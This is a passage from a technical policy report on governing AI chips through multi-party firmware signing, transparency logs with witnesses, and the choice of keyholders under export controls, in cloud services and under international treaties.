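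Petrie and Aarne also consider making some of the rules permanent, for example a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no group of signers could take away. But then nobody could fix a security flaw in the permanent part without the cooperation of the chips' users.

### When the hardware ignores the rule

The chip's designer can get around a requirement for any number of signatures by building in a secret key that the boot code also accepts, or a circuit that skips the check. An attacker with physical access may be able to bypass the check even on a chip without such a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that the check passes by mistake. However many signatures the flexHEG program counts, it ends with a single true or false result, so an attacker who can flip that result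 doesn't need any signatures. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results.

To counter tampering at the design stage, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design of the processor that enforces the rules and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to buy three such processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them, and act on the answer that at least two give. One compromised processor then could not approve rogue firmware alone. But they warn that using several suppliers may make it more likely that one bad processor sabotages the chip.

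## How far does a public log of signed firmware help?

If enough signers collude or are compelled, they can approve rogue firmware and show it only to its targets. A transparency log is meant to prevent that secrecy. It is a public list of signed firmware, built so that the operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without leaving proof. A listing doesn't mean the firmware is safe, and the log keeps firmware off a chip only if something checks the log first.

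### Proving that a file is on the list

Most logs use a Merkle tree, a structure in which one hash stands for the whole list. Each entry describes one release, typically by its name, version and hash. The operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For eight entries with hashes $h_1$ to $h_8$, write $h_{12}$ for $H(h_1, h_2)$, $h_{1234}$ for $H(h_{12}, h_{34})$, and so on. The root is

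$$R_8 = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678})$$

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result is called a signed tree head, or a checkpoint in some logs.

Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a certain release is entry 6. It computes $h_6$ from the release itself. The operator supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes, $h_5$, $h_{78}$ and $h_{1234}$, and the verifier computes

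$$h_{56} = H(h_5, h_6), \qquad h_{5678} = H(h_{56}, h_{78}), \qquad R_8 = H(h_{1234}, h_{5678})$$

If the computed hash equals the signed root, the release is in the log. To fake a proof, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash takes 32.

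A consistency proof shows that the list has only grown. Suppose a reader saw the log when it had six entries and kept the root, $R_6 = H(h_{1234}, h_{56})$. To connect $R_6$ with the new root, $R_8$, the operator supplies $h_{1234}$, $h_{56}$ and $h_{78}$. The reader hashes the first two together, which should give $R_6$, and then computes $H(h_{1234}, H(h_{56}, h_{78}))$, which should give $R_8$. If the operator had replaced entry 3, $h_{1234}$ would have changed, and the operator could not find three hashes that produce both roots.

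### One operator, two lists

Inclusion and consistency proofs don't show that everybody is looking at the same log. An operator could prepare two trees that share their first seven entries. Entry 8 is an ordinary release in the public tree and rogue firmware meant for one customer in the other. The operator signs both roots and shows the second only to that customer. The rogue entry passes the inclusion check against the second root, and both trees are consistent with the seven-entry log that the customer saw the day before. The customer could detect this only by comparing roots with someone else.

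In a split view, or equivocation, different users see different versions of the log. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that the operator may be innocent, because a thief with the log's signing key can show false trees to chosen victims.

Witnesses are the usual remedy. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a new tree head only after a consistency proof links that head to those it has already signed. A witness that has signed the public tree of eight entries will therefore refuse to sign the customer's tree. One honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows. But readers who rely on different witnesses could still see different trees, so each reader should require signatures from a fixed number of witnesses in a known group.

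The number of witnesses a reader requires has to be more than half the group. If a reader accepts any two of five, the operator can get two honest witnesses to sign one tree and two others to sign a different tree. If the reader requires k of n, any two sets of k witnesses share at least $2k - n$ members. Under a 4-of-5 rule, at least three witnesses would have to sign both trees. Syta and colleagues give a larger example, in which 1,000 colluding witnesses out of more than 3,000 cannot split the log.

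Witnesses check that the operator hasn't rewritten the log, not whether its entries are legitimate, so they would sign a log full of rogue firmware. Monitors copy each new entry and look for any that shouldn't be there.

### From websites to firmware

Web browsers trust a website because a company called a certificate authority has issued a certificate vouching for its public key. Any of the hundreds of certificate authorities can vouch for any website. Attackers broke into two of them, DigiNotar and Comodo, and used the access to impersonate popular sites. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* says the system has greatly reduced the number of wrongly issued certificates.

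A chipmaker with an attestation root is much like a certificate authority. If it logged every device certificate, a verifier could reject a forged one without access to the chipmaker's private records. The chipmaker might object that the length of the log would reveal how many chips it makes.

*Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) adapts the idea to Debian, a version of Linux on which many others are based. Debian already signs a file that lists the hash of every package in a release. Hof and Carle's design logs that file, the public keys of everyone allowed to upload packages, and the source code. The user's computer then asks for an inclusion proof for the release file. To make split views harder, the operator submits the log's roots to a second log that someone else runs. Hof and Carle tested the system by replaying more than 3,000 real updates from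 two years, and found many irregularities, including a substantial number of bugs.

Syta and colleagues designed CoSi to protect devices that can't contact a log. Before a tree head, certificate or firmware file is released, witnesses countersign it, and the device rejects anything without enough countersignatures. CoSi combines the witnesses' Schnorr signatures into one of about 100 bytes, so the device has little extra to store or check. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses, far more than firmware would need, signed in about two seconds.

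Ford (2016), in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, applied CoSi to the dispute over the San Bernardino iPhone. Suppose iPhones required countersignatures from witnesses, and a government secretly ordered Apple to sign a backdoored iOS 11.2.1. To comply, Apple would have to send the file to the witnesses. They might not find the backdoor, but they would see two different files labelled 11.2.1. If the government chose an unusual label such as 11.2.1.1, they would see a signed release that hardly anyone had received. Either would give security researchers a reason to analyze the file.

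### Logs now in use

Google logs the firmware of its phones from the Pixel 6 onwards. Each entry contains the build's name and a hash covering the operating-system images. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* first discusses the threat of a malicious image signed with Google's own key. Publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so a thief with only the key couldn't add the image, and an owner who checked would find it missing from the log.

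Few owners will check, since they have to connect the phone to a computer and run a command-line tool. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023), which announced the log, said most of them would never need to, because the phone verifies its own software at startup. That verification doesn't help if the thief has the key it relies on. The simple version of the check also gets both values from the phone's operating system, and a rogue system could supply those of a genuine release. Google offers a fuller procedure for people who want more certainty.

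In May 2026 Google extended logging to its Android apps and the operating system components it updates separately. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a "certificate of intent". The Hacker News (2026) covered the announcement alongside an attack on DAEMON Tools in which the installers came from the official website and carried the developers' real signatures. But a log entry is only as reliable a record of intent as the publisher's procedures allow. When 3mdeb released the wrong Dasharo build, it meant to publish the file it chose, so it would have logged that file too.

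Apple's log covers Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which Apple logs measurements of all the code on these servers, and a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. The original servers use Apple's own chips, so the chip designer is logging its own firmware. Apple also promised to release the bootloader and the security processor's firmware unencrypted.

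In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, on servers with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same transparency rules will apply to everything from the firmware up, and an append-only ledger will list the hardware in use. Apple promised to publish all the binaries, and Google Cloud describes an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect. Components that could leak user data must attest through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's attestation root could not forge the whole set of reports. Apple was introducing these protections gradually over the summer.

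Microsoft's Signing Transparency log covers four of its own cloud services, including the one that verifies attestations for customers. Microsoft lists firmware as a possible use, but none of the four is a firmware product. The log's signing keys stay inside enclaves, which prove they are genuine by attestation. IOActive's *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025) found that the log met its security commitments but that some assurances depend on the hardware and on system secrets. Such a log would be a poor check on the company that made the processors, because someone with that company's attestation root might be able to pass off a fake machine as part of the log.

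Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, runs a public log called Rekor. Sigstore still planned to build witnessing into the log when it released the second version, according to its *Rekor v2 GA*. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* shows that the chipmaker already uses the log by default for attestations from a software tool called AICR. These attestations are signed statements about software and don't cover a GPU's boot.

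NVIDIA describes a central repository of reference values for its GPU firmware. Anyone can request the list of identifiers, and an example on the wiki of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, includes GPU drivers, graphics-board firmware, network cards and switches. Outsiders can watch this list for new releases. But unless NVIDIA also records each version of the list in an append-only log, it could withdraw an entry or give one customer a different answer. An outsider could partly make up for this by downloading the reference values every day and logging their hashes.

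The witness networks are small. An early one, OmniWitness, covered logs for the Go programming language, Sigstore, Android and LVFS, the service that delivers many PC makers' firmware updates to Linux users. Its successor uses dedicated devices called ArmoredWitness, and transparency.dev counts 15 of them with custodians around the world. Google's TrustFabric team is responsible for all 15, so transparency.dev wants more independent operators. Other operators have started. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness and says the production one is under construction, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its witness is likely to hit bugs. A regulator could hardly rely on services at this stage to decide whether thousands of AI chips may run.

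### Who asks for the proof?

Microsoft describes its log as providing "detection over prevention". Whether a log can also prevent harm depends on who requires proof that the firmware was logged, and when they require it.

| Who demands the proof | Example | What happens to unlogged firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A PC with Boot Guard | It runs, and the log contains no trace of it |
| The owner, if curious | Pixel phones | It runs until the owner checks and removes it |
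| The verifier | Private Cloud Compute | It runs, but users' devices send it no data |
| The chip, before loading the file | Ford's proposal | It doesn't run |

A regulator could follow Apple's example and reject any report from a governed chip if its measurements aren't in the log. Like any hash comparison, this fails if rogue firmware can influence the measurement, and it can't cover AMD's own firmware, which reports identify only by version number. It also can't stop an owner from running unlogged firmware between reports.

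Having the chip itself check that firmware is in the log closes that gap. As with a k-of-n rule, the first check has to be in read-only memory, along with the public keys of the log and its witnesses or a hash of those keys, so this protection can't be added to chips already sold.

The chip doesn't need a network connection to check that its firmware was logged. Rekor returns the inclusion proof when someone uploads an entry, and Sigstore recommends keeping it with the signed file. Google's *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0* describes code for doing the same on phones, with the manufacturer storing the proof alongside the firmware. According to a copy of the instructions hosted by the phone company Unplugged, the phone verifies the proof at startup or during an update, using a log key it already holds.

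An offline chip can't compare roots with anyone, so a signature from the log alone would leave it open to a split view. The file should therefore also carry the witnesses' signatures. For a log of a million entries and ten witnesses, the proof and ten ordinary 64-byte signatures would take about 1.3 kilobytes, or about 47 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87 signatures. A chip that requires witnesses can't accept an update when too many of them are unavailable, so the number it requires has to be a compromise, as with signers.

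An offline chip also can't detect anything that happened after the proof was made. An inclusion proof never expires, and a release with a serious flaw stays in the log permanently, so a log doesn't replace the version counter.

### What a hash leaves out

A Pixel log entry is two lines of text, and a chipmaker could log its firmware in the same way without revealing any code. Outsiders would learn that a release existed, and anyone with a copy could confirm that it was the logged one, but they would not learn from the log what the firmware did. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* says that a hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. The paper makes this point about software in general, but it matters most for closed firmware such as Nvidia's.

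At a minimum, the operator should publish the file as well as the hash. Apple promises to release its server software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner, so logged code could run for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log still binds Apple to a particular file, so Apple can't publish a cleaned-up version later.

Source code is easier to inspect than a binary, and reproducible builds let readers test whether the binary came from that source. Hof and Carle's monitors would rebuild each changed package and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, the fault lies with the archive that compiled the package. If they match and the source contains a backdoor, the uploader's signature identifies the person responsible. Microsoft's documentation suggests logging the source version, the build number and the measurements together. An auditor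 could then see what the company says it compiled, but would need to rebuild it to confirm that.

Some products already allow that. The messaging app Signal has reproducible builds on Android, though davek says in *Binaries Under Doormats* that Apple's rules for apps make them impossible on iPhones. The ArmoredWitness device has open hardware, reproducible builds and a log for its own firmware. The personal blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, by flyingpenguin, objects that without a reproducible build nobody outside Apple can confirm that its servers run the published source. The objection is fair, but outsiders can still disassemble the published binaries.

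Someone still has to review the logged firmware. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities when it assessed Caliptra's firmware, and the developers fixed them before the report came out. The assessment was part of an Open Compute Project programme that publishes short reports on reviewed firmware. A verifier could accept only logged releases that also have such a report, but that would delay updates, including urgent ones.

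### When nobody looks

An attacker can also follow all of the log's rules and count on nobody noticing. Hof and Carle call one form of this the hidden version attack. The attacker logs a malicious version 1.2.1, delivers it only to the victim, and immediately releases a clean 1.3.0 to everyone else. Every proof is valid, and other users never see 1.2.1. The package's maintainer would notice the extra release, unless the maintainer is the attacker.

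Hof and Carle's defence is to publish updates on a fixed schedule, or to raise an alarm when two come close together. A chipmaker could promise the same, but it would need exceptions for urgent security fixes, and an attacker could claim one. An extra release is also easier to hide among many. Nvidia's list has separate entries for different boards and driver versions, so one more might look routine. The bugs in Debian's records suggest that monitors who often see innocent irregularities may stop investigating them.

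Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes monitoring software for Rekor that can alert developers to releases they didn't make. A chipmaker has a strong reason to run similar software, because it knows exactly which files it meant to sign. Its monitor would be no use against the chipmaker itself, or against a government that had forced it to sign, so foreign customers or rival states would have to watch the log for those cases.

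People may also trust a log more than they should. The user study in *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) found that greater transparency made participants more comfortable sharing personal data, but that they had misconceptions about what transparency meant.

### An order to leave an entry out

A government that can compel a signature might also order the chipmaker not to log the file. That order is enough if no chip or verifier checks for proof that the file was logged. If they do check, the government also has to compel the log's operator and enough witnesses.

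Ford showed in 2016 that forging a certificate Chrome would accept required the cooperation of only one certificate authority and two log operators, and many of each were within American jurisdiction. A government could have compelled all three in secret, kept the false entries off the public logs, and prevented the target device from contacting anyone who would notice. What Ford calls gossip, where software shares what it has seen with other computers, doesn't solve this. A backdoored update can switch the sharing off, and the FBI could have kept the San Bernardino phone offline.

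Witnesses in several countries make such an order much harder to carry out, because no single government can compel them all. Witnesses are also easier to recruit than extra signers, because a signer ought to examine the firmware before approving it, while a witness can run automatic checks and sign within seconds. A company or charity might agree to be a witness even if it lacks the staff to review the chipmaker's code.

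The chipmaker would then be unable to sign firmware secretly. That might be a defence under Australian law, but the government could demand that the company build the ability to do so. It is unclear whether building it would create a systemic weakness, which the law forbids. In Britain, logging the firmware might itself breach the secrecy of a notice, though no court has decided whether it would.

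### What a log would have changed

A log would not have helped the MSI computers already sold when the keys leaked, because Boot Guard cannot require proof that firmware has been logged. To start rogue firmware on computers that did require it, a thief would have needed both the Boot Guard keys and whatever credentials MSI used to submit log entries. If MSI had kept those credentials on the same servers as the keys, the thief could have logged the firmware, but MSI could have noticed an entry it didn't recognise.

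The log could also keep legitimate older firmware usable after a leak, because a witnessed log fixes the order of entries. If the key leaked after entry 5,000, verifiers could still accept the releases it signed up to that entry and reject any logged later. Nobody could insert a forgery among the first 5,000 entries without breaking the consistency proofs. Operators would have time to install firmware signed with a new key, and even a product with only one fused key hash could continue to attest with its existing firmware. The chipmaker would have to know roughly when the key was stolen, or choose an early cut-off to be safe.

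A log check that used a secure hash function would have helped against EntrySign too. Google's altered microcode passed AMD's weak signature check, but its SHA-256 hash would not have matched the hash of any logged update.

A public log helps less against compelled signing. In the San Bernardino case the order was public from the start, and Apple could have logged the version the FBI wanted and still run it on the phone. A log makes it harder to keep the signing secret, but it doesn't make the firmware less effective or give a company grounds to refuse an order, so it doesn't deter a government that doesn't mind publicity.

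Secrecy would matter a great deal to a state that wanted to exempt its own data centres from a treaty. Suppose the treaty's chips use code in read-only memory to measure firmware and load only files with a witnessed proof. The state could compel the chipmaker to sign firmware that omits the licence check, but the file's hash would have to appear in a log that a rival state was watching. The rival could then ask to see the file and treat a refusal as suspicious. It still couldn't tell from the log which machines had run the file.

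Sabotage hidden in an ordinary update would not raise an alarm in the log, because every customer receives the same file. But the firmware would have to contain code that recognises its targets, by serial number or some outside signal, and anyone who kept the published binary could search it for that code after a failure.

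## Who should hold the signing keys for governed chips?

The best choice of signers depends on who has to trust the chip's attestations and whom they suspect. A regulator enforcing export controls suspects the chip's owner. A cloud customer suspects the company that runs the server. States in a treaty suspect one another and any chipmaker that a rival government can pressure.

| Setting | Who could sign the firmware | Who would read the log | What could still go wrong |
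|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The chipmaker and the regulator | The regulator, the chipmaker and foreign buyers | The owner tampers with the hardware, or the exporting government misuses both signatures |
| Cloud computing | The chipmaker and the cloud provider | Customers' auditors and outside researchers | One government orders both companies to sign, or the provider extracts a device key |
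| Treaty | Every major state in the treaty | Every member state | The states can't agree on an update, or one of them runs chips that nobody else knows about |

### One country's export controls

The simplest setting is one where a single government writes the rules and no rival has to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III*, the companion to their technical report on flexHEG, that a mechanism used this way can work without international trust, although openness about what it does would still be valuable.

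The firmware in Petrie's 2024 licensing design lacks a second signer. The regulator could be that signer if its own key were in the chip's fuses. Petrie would let chipmakers distribute licences but not make licensing decisions, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

Splitting the licensing key among several regulators, as Petrie suggested, does not protect a foreign buyer if they all belong to the same government. The buyer's best protection is to watch the log for a special build and refuse any update it distrusts. But a buyer that can refuse updates can also refuse new restrictions, so the regulator would want old firmware to stop working after a while.

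The owner's physical access to the chip remains a problem. Ansari cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that the H100's security features do not protect the GPU itself from physical attack. Ansari would accept imperfect protection for governed chips as long as cheating costs companies and smugglers more than complying, and cheating by states leaves evidence that an inspector can find.

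### A cloud customer

*EnclaveX* (2026) explains that confidential computing is meant to free customers from having to trust the cloud provider's software. The provider's signature on the firmware can still protect them from a thief or government that has only the chipmaker's key, but not from a dishonest provider that has obtained that key. To guard against such a provider, customers need a log that their own software checks before sending any data, as Apple's devices do.

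Few customers would read the log themselves. A hospital, for example, would depend on auditors, larger customers and independent researchers to notice a strange entry. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives some of this checking to the operator. In the protected zones that hold an AI model's weights, accelerators must run only signed code, including the operator's own programs, and the operator must check attestations continuously and keep a tamper-evident log. These measures help an operator guard against intruders, but a customer worried about the operator itself also needs witnesses outside the company.

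Detection is often enough for a cloud customer, who can stop sending data and change provider. But changing provider doesn't help much if the customer is worried about an order from the chipmaker's government and the new provider uses the same chips.

### A treaty between rivals

Aarne and Petrie's treaty scheme gives the signing keys to a small group of "approvers", which would probably be major states or blocs. The factory puts the approvers' public keys into the flexHEG processor that sits beside each AI chip. The basic version has three rules:

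1. Every approver must sign each new version of the firmware, which contains the rules for using the chip.
2. Each version has a limited lifetime, for example three months. When it runs out, the chip locks until the owner installs a newer version.
3. A majority of the approvers can extend the lifetime of the current version.

Requiring every approver's signature prevents a group of states from writing rules to suit themselves. It also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how strict the rules are. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows negotiations, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share a single approver.

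The alternative is to let a large majority change the rules. Suppose a new version needs 7 of 10 votes. A state with 4 votes can block it, but a state with 3 can't. The others could then pass a rule that slows down the type of AI chip the outvoted state uses most, or threaten to do so unless it shares its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. They add that a state unsure whether it would ever be outvoted might accept majority rule as protection against another state becoming too powerful.

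Expiry dates are necessary because otherwise an owner could avoid a stricter rule by never updating. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with lifetimes of about a month, so that bugs get fixed quickly, and lengthening them as the firmware matures. The chip needs a secure clock, because if it only counted its own working cycles, an owner could leave it idle and use the remaining cycles later under the old rules. In the technical report, Petrie and Aarne suggest an alternative in which each operating licence sets a minimum firmware version and the chip stops if its version is lower.

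Neither method makes every chip change at once. With a three-month lifetime, a state could wait until the last day to install a stricter version, while rivals that updated promptly would already be following it. Those rivals could not go back, because the chips block reinstalling old firmware.

### Three approvers and one deadline

Suppose the approvers are A, B and C, and version 7 expires on 31 March. In February they draft version 8, which lowers the limit on the size of training runs.

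If C refuses to sign and there is no extension rule, every chip locks on 1 April, so C can demand concessions in return for its signature. C's position is strongest if it has secretly found a way around the mechanism, because its own chips keep working while everyone else's stop. With the extension rule, A and B can keep version 7 running until the end of June, so C can block the lower limit but can't shut down its rivals.

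In another case, all three sign version 8, and C then secretly signs an extension of version 7 for a hidden data centre. If an extension needs only one signature, the chips there continue under the old limit because they cannot detect that version 8 exists. If it needs two, C needs another signer's help.

In the last case, A and B say that they will sign neither version 8 nor an extension unless C shares its best AI models. C can't reach two signatures alone, so its chips will lock on 1 April if it refuses. A's and B's chips would lock too, so the threat is credible only if A and B would lose less than C, perhaps because they own fewer governed chips or have more old chips without the mechanism.

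| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can secretly extend old firmware | Who can lock every chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | Only all three together |
| 2 | Any two | Any two |
| 3 | Only all three together | Any one |

If an extension needs $m$ of $n$ signatures, a secret extension takes $m$ conspirators and a lockout takes $n - m + 1$. These numbers add up to $n + 1$, so for a fixed number of approvers, making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With five approvers and three required signatures, each abuse takes three states, which is better than two, but all five must agree on every new version.

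A lockout would do less harm if expired chips fell back to permanent basic rules that allowed small-scale computing. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions, and that major states would still not accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely. They also consider accepting the veto, on the view that AI development could affect everyone and should have every major state's consent. The veto could then apply only to research chips, so that a dispute wouldn't shut down hospitals or banks that use AI.

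### Proving that nobody signed

If A accuses C of signing a secret extension, C will find it hard to prove that it didn't. Signing leaves no trace on the key, and even if C let inspectors examine one signing machine, it could have used a secret copy of the key on another.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key inside a flexHEG processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs. The processor would refuse to sign two updates or extensions that conflict. Suppose C's device signs version 8 as number 41. If C then asks it to extend version 7 for the same period, it refuses. If the device did sign the extension, that signature would be number 42. A could detect the missing signature by sending the device a nonce and requesting a signed report of the counter, which would show 42 when A had seen only 41 signatures.

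The device would have to generate the key itself and never release it. Backups are difficult because C could use a spare device, with the same key but a separate counter, to make the secret signature. Without a backup, a broken device could permanently block approval of new versions under the treaty. C would also keep the device on its own territory and might be able to break into it. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

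If chips accept an extension only with proof that it is in a witnessed log, C has to publish the extension before its chips will run it. This makes a secret signature useless, though the log can't prove that C never made one. The treaty would have to require enough witnesses outside C's control.

The log would also stop A and B from signing an extension and giving it only to their own data centres, leaving C's chips to lock. An extension is a small file, so the log could hold all of it, and C could download and install it. For this to work, the chips must refuse any extension that applies only to certain serial numbers.

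Another remedy is to have chips report which version they are running. C could then put some chips in a hidden data centre and claim they couldn't report because they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie call this the "missing chips problem" and suggest refusing operating licences to the missing chips.

### Other ways to divide control

Licences also need a signer. Aarne and Petrie describe a consensus off-switch, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to run a chip. Chips stop working only if all of those states refuse. This makes it hard to use licences as a political weapon, but a member state could break the treaty and keep licensing its own chips, including any it claimed were missing. The rule is therefore better suited to controlling smugglers and states outside the treaty than to controlling members.

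Ansari describes proposals in which a large training run starts only after all the parties have signed. Any one party could then block a run, including a harmless one.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each of which blocks part of the chip's work unless it has received a recent licence. An attacker without the licensing key would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the chip. To protect the key from theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. Encrypted backups would be kept in different places, because destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. The matching public keys are built into the circuits and couldn't be replaced after a leak, but giving each batch of chips a different key would limit the damage. Petrie leaves the rules for joint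 approval to future work.

Baker and colleagues suggest letting the inspected state keep the licensing keys. Only a few known chips in that state could approve licences, and its rival would monitor all communication with them. The rival would learn of every licence but couldn't refuse one, so it would have to respond to a suspicious licence by other means, such as sanctions or leaving the treaty. This arrangement is easier for a state to accept than a foreign off-switch. Someone could still sabotage the approving chips, so Baker and colleagues would keep spares in highly secure places.

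States could also share control through the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two security processors, each designed and made by a different bloc to the same specification. Everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other, so countries outside both blocs could rely on the chip as long as the blocs didn't collude. But either bloc could disable the device by making its own processor produce a wrong output. Both blocs would also have to trust the casing around the processors, perhaps by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie give a rise in security costs from 5% to 10% of the chip's price as an example of a tolerable expense.

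Rival states may not need to sign each other's rules. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the chips report what they do but don't block anything, and a state that breaks the agreement faces retaliation. Owners could update their chips when they liked, because each report would identify the rules the chip was following. The states would still need reference values that both trusted, and the joint method of Baker and colleagues could supply them without relying on the chipmaker's list.

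Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare the two kinds of agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the first state to break the agreement wins with probability P, then cheating pays only if

$$1.5 \times 0.9 \times P > 1$$

or when P is above about 74%. Enforced rules could raise P, because a state that found a way around them would gain a lead while its rivals' chips still obeyed. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. The result depends heavily on the assumed value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating pays once P passes 56%, which is not much better than even odds.

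### What signing rules leave open

No approval rule stops a manufacturer from using the attestation root to certify a fake chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table of device public keys, so outsiders could compare the tables and notice a chip missing from one.

The factory could also make altered chips. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each major bloc there, having someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor, and examining about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) of including at least one. With ten altered devices, the chance would be only 1%. Large-scale cheating on training runs would need many altered chips, but they warn that stealing a powerful model might take only one.

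Requiring every approver to sign could slow urgent security patches. Each approver would want time to check the patch, and a state already exploiting the flaw would have a reason to delay. If the approvers couldn't agree, the extension rule would keep the flawed version in use. Publishing the patch for review could also reveal the flaw to people whose chips are still unpatched.

Aarne and Petrie favour open designs that the approvers can read before signing, such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, a small operating-system core whose code has been mathematically proved correct. They also want the designers to justify each choice to the other states, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in encryption standards. Nvidia might still be able to keep its GPU firmware secret. In one flexHEG design, all data entering or leaving the GPU passes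 through the separate processor, which does not need to know how the GPU works internally. The approvers would then need to read and sign only that processor's firmware.

A signing rule has no effect on chips that don't enforce it. Petrie suggests pressing owners to install licensing firmware on existing chips by making it a condition of future purchases or of the warranty. A treaty would need more, and Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and a recall of some to add the security hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will keep running for years with few or no guarantees. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions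 of chips have no known owner.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the licence-signing key is in effect the governing authority, whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives. Ansari warns that governments could use such controls to suppress research, and that established AI companies could influence them to keep out competitors. Aarne and Petrie would restrict enforcement to specialised AI chips, leaving personal devices alone. They also want member states to write limits into their own laws, and some approved uses to be permanently exempt from later rules. These limits would protect a chip's owner only if the hardware enforced them, since states could change their own laws.

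### How close any of this is

Ansari's 2026 survey rates cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties as speculative and states that "No prototype exists." It lists unsolved questions about how to manage the keys, what happens when a signer doesn't respond, and who chooses the signers. Approving firmware is easier. Researchers have already tested group approval of firmware on a smart-meter board, and Caliptra checks two parties' signatures. Nobody has shown a system that rival governments run together. *Resourced Authority*, published four months after Ansari's survey, is a theoretical model that treats the choice of keyholder as an assumption.

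Changing the hardware would take longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chipmaker would need one to four years to add the processor to its designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to fall out of use at the frontier. If work began in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card that connects AI chips to each other could be faster because it doesn't require a new chip. They estimate that developing such a version would cost \$10 million to \$100 million. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach because Ansari still classed flexHEG in April 2026 as needing research and development.

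A treaty could start without any of these signatures. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include off-switches, four require an authority to approve training runs and three include firmware licences. Their own approach relies on gathering the chips in buildings monitored by inspectors, cameras and power meters. If the monitoring leaves doubt, the operator cuts the power to the whole building. They see on-chip licences mainly as a way to make a shutdown unnecessary and the treaty easier to accept.
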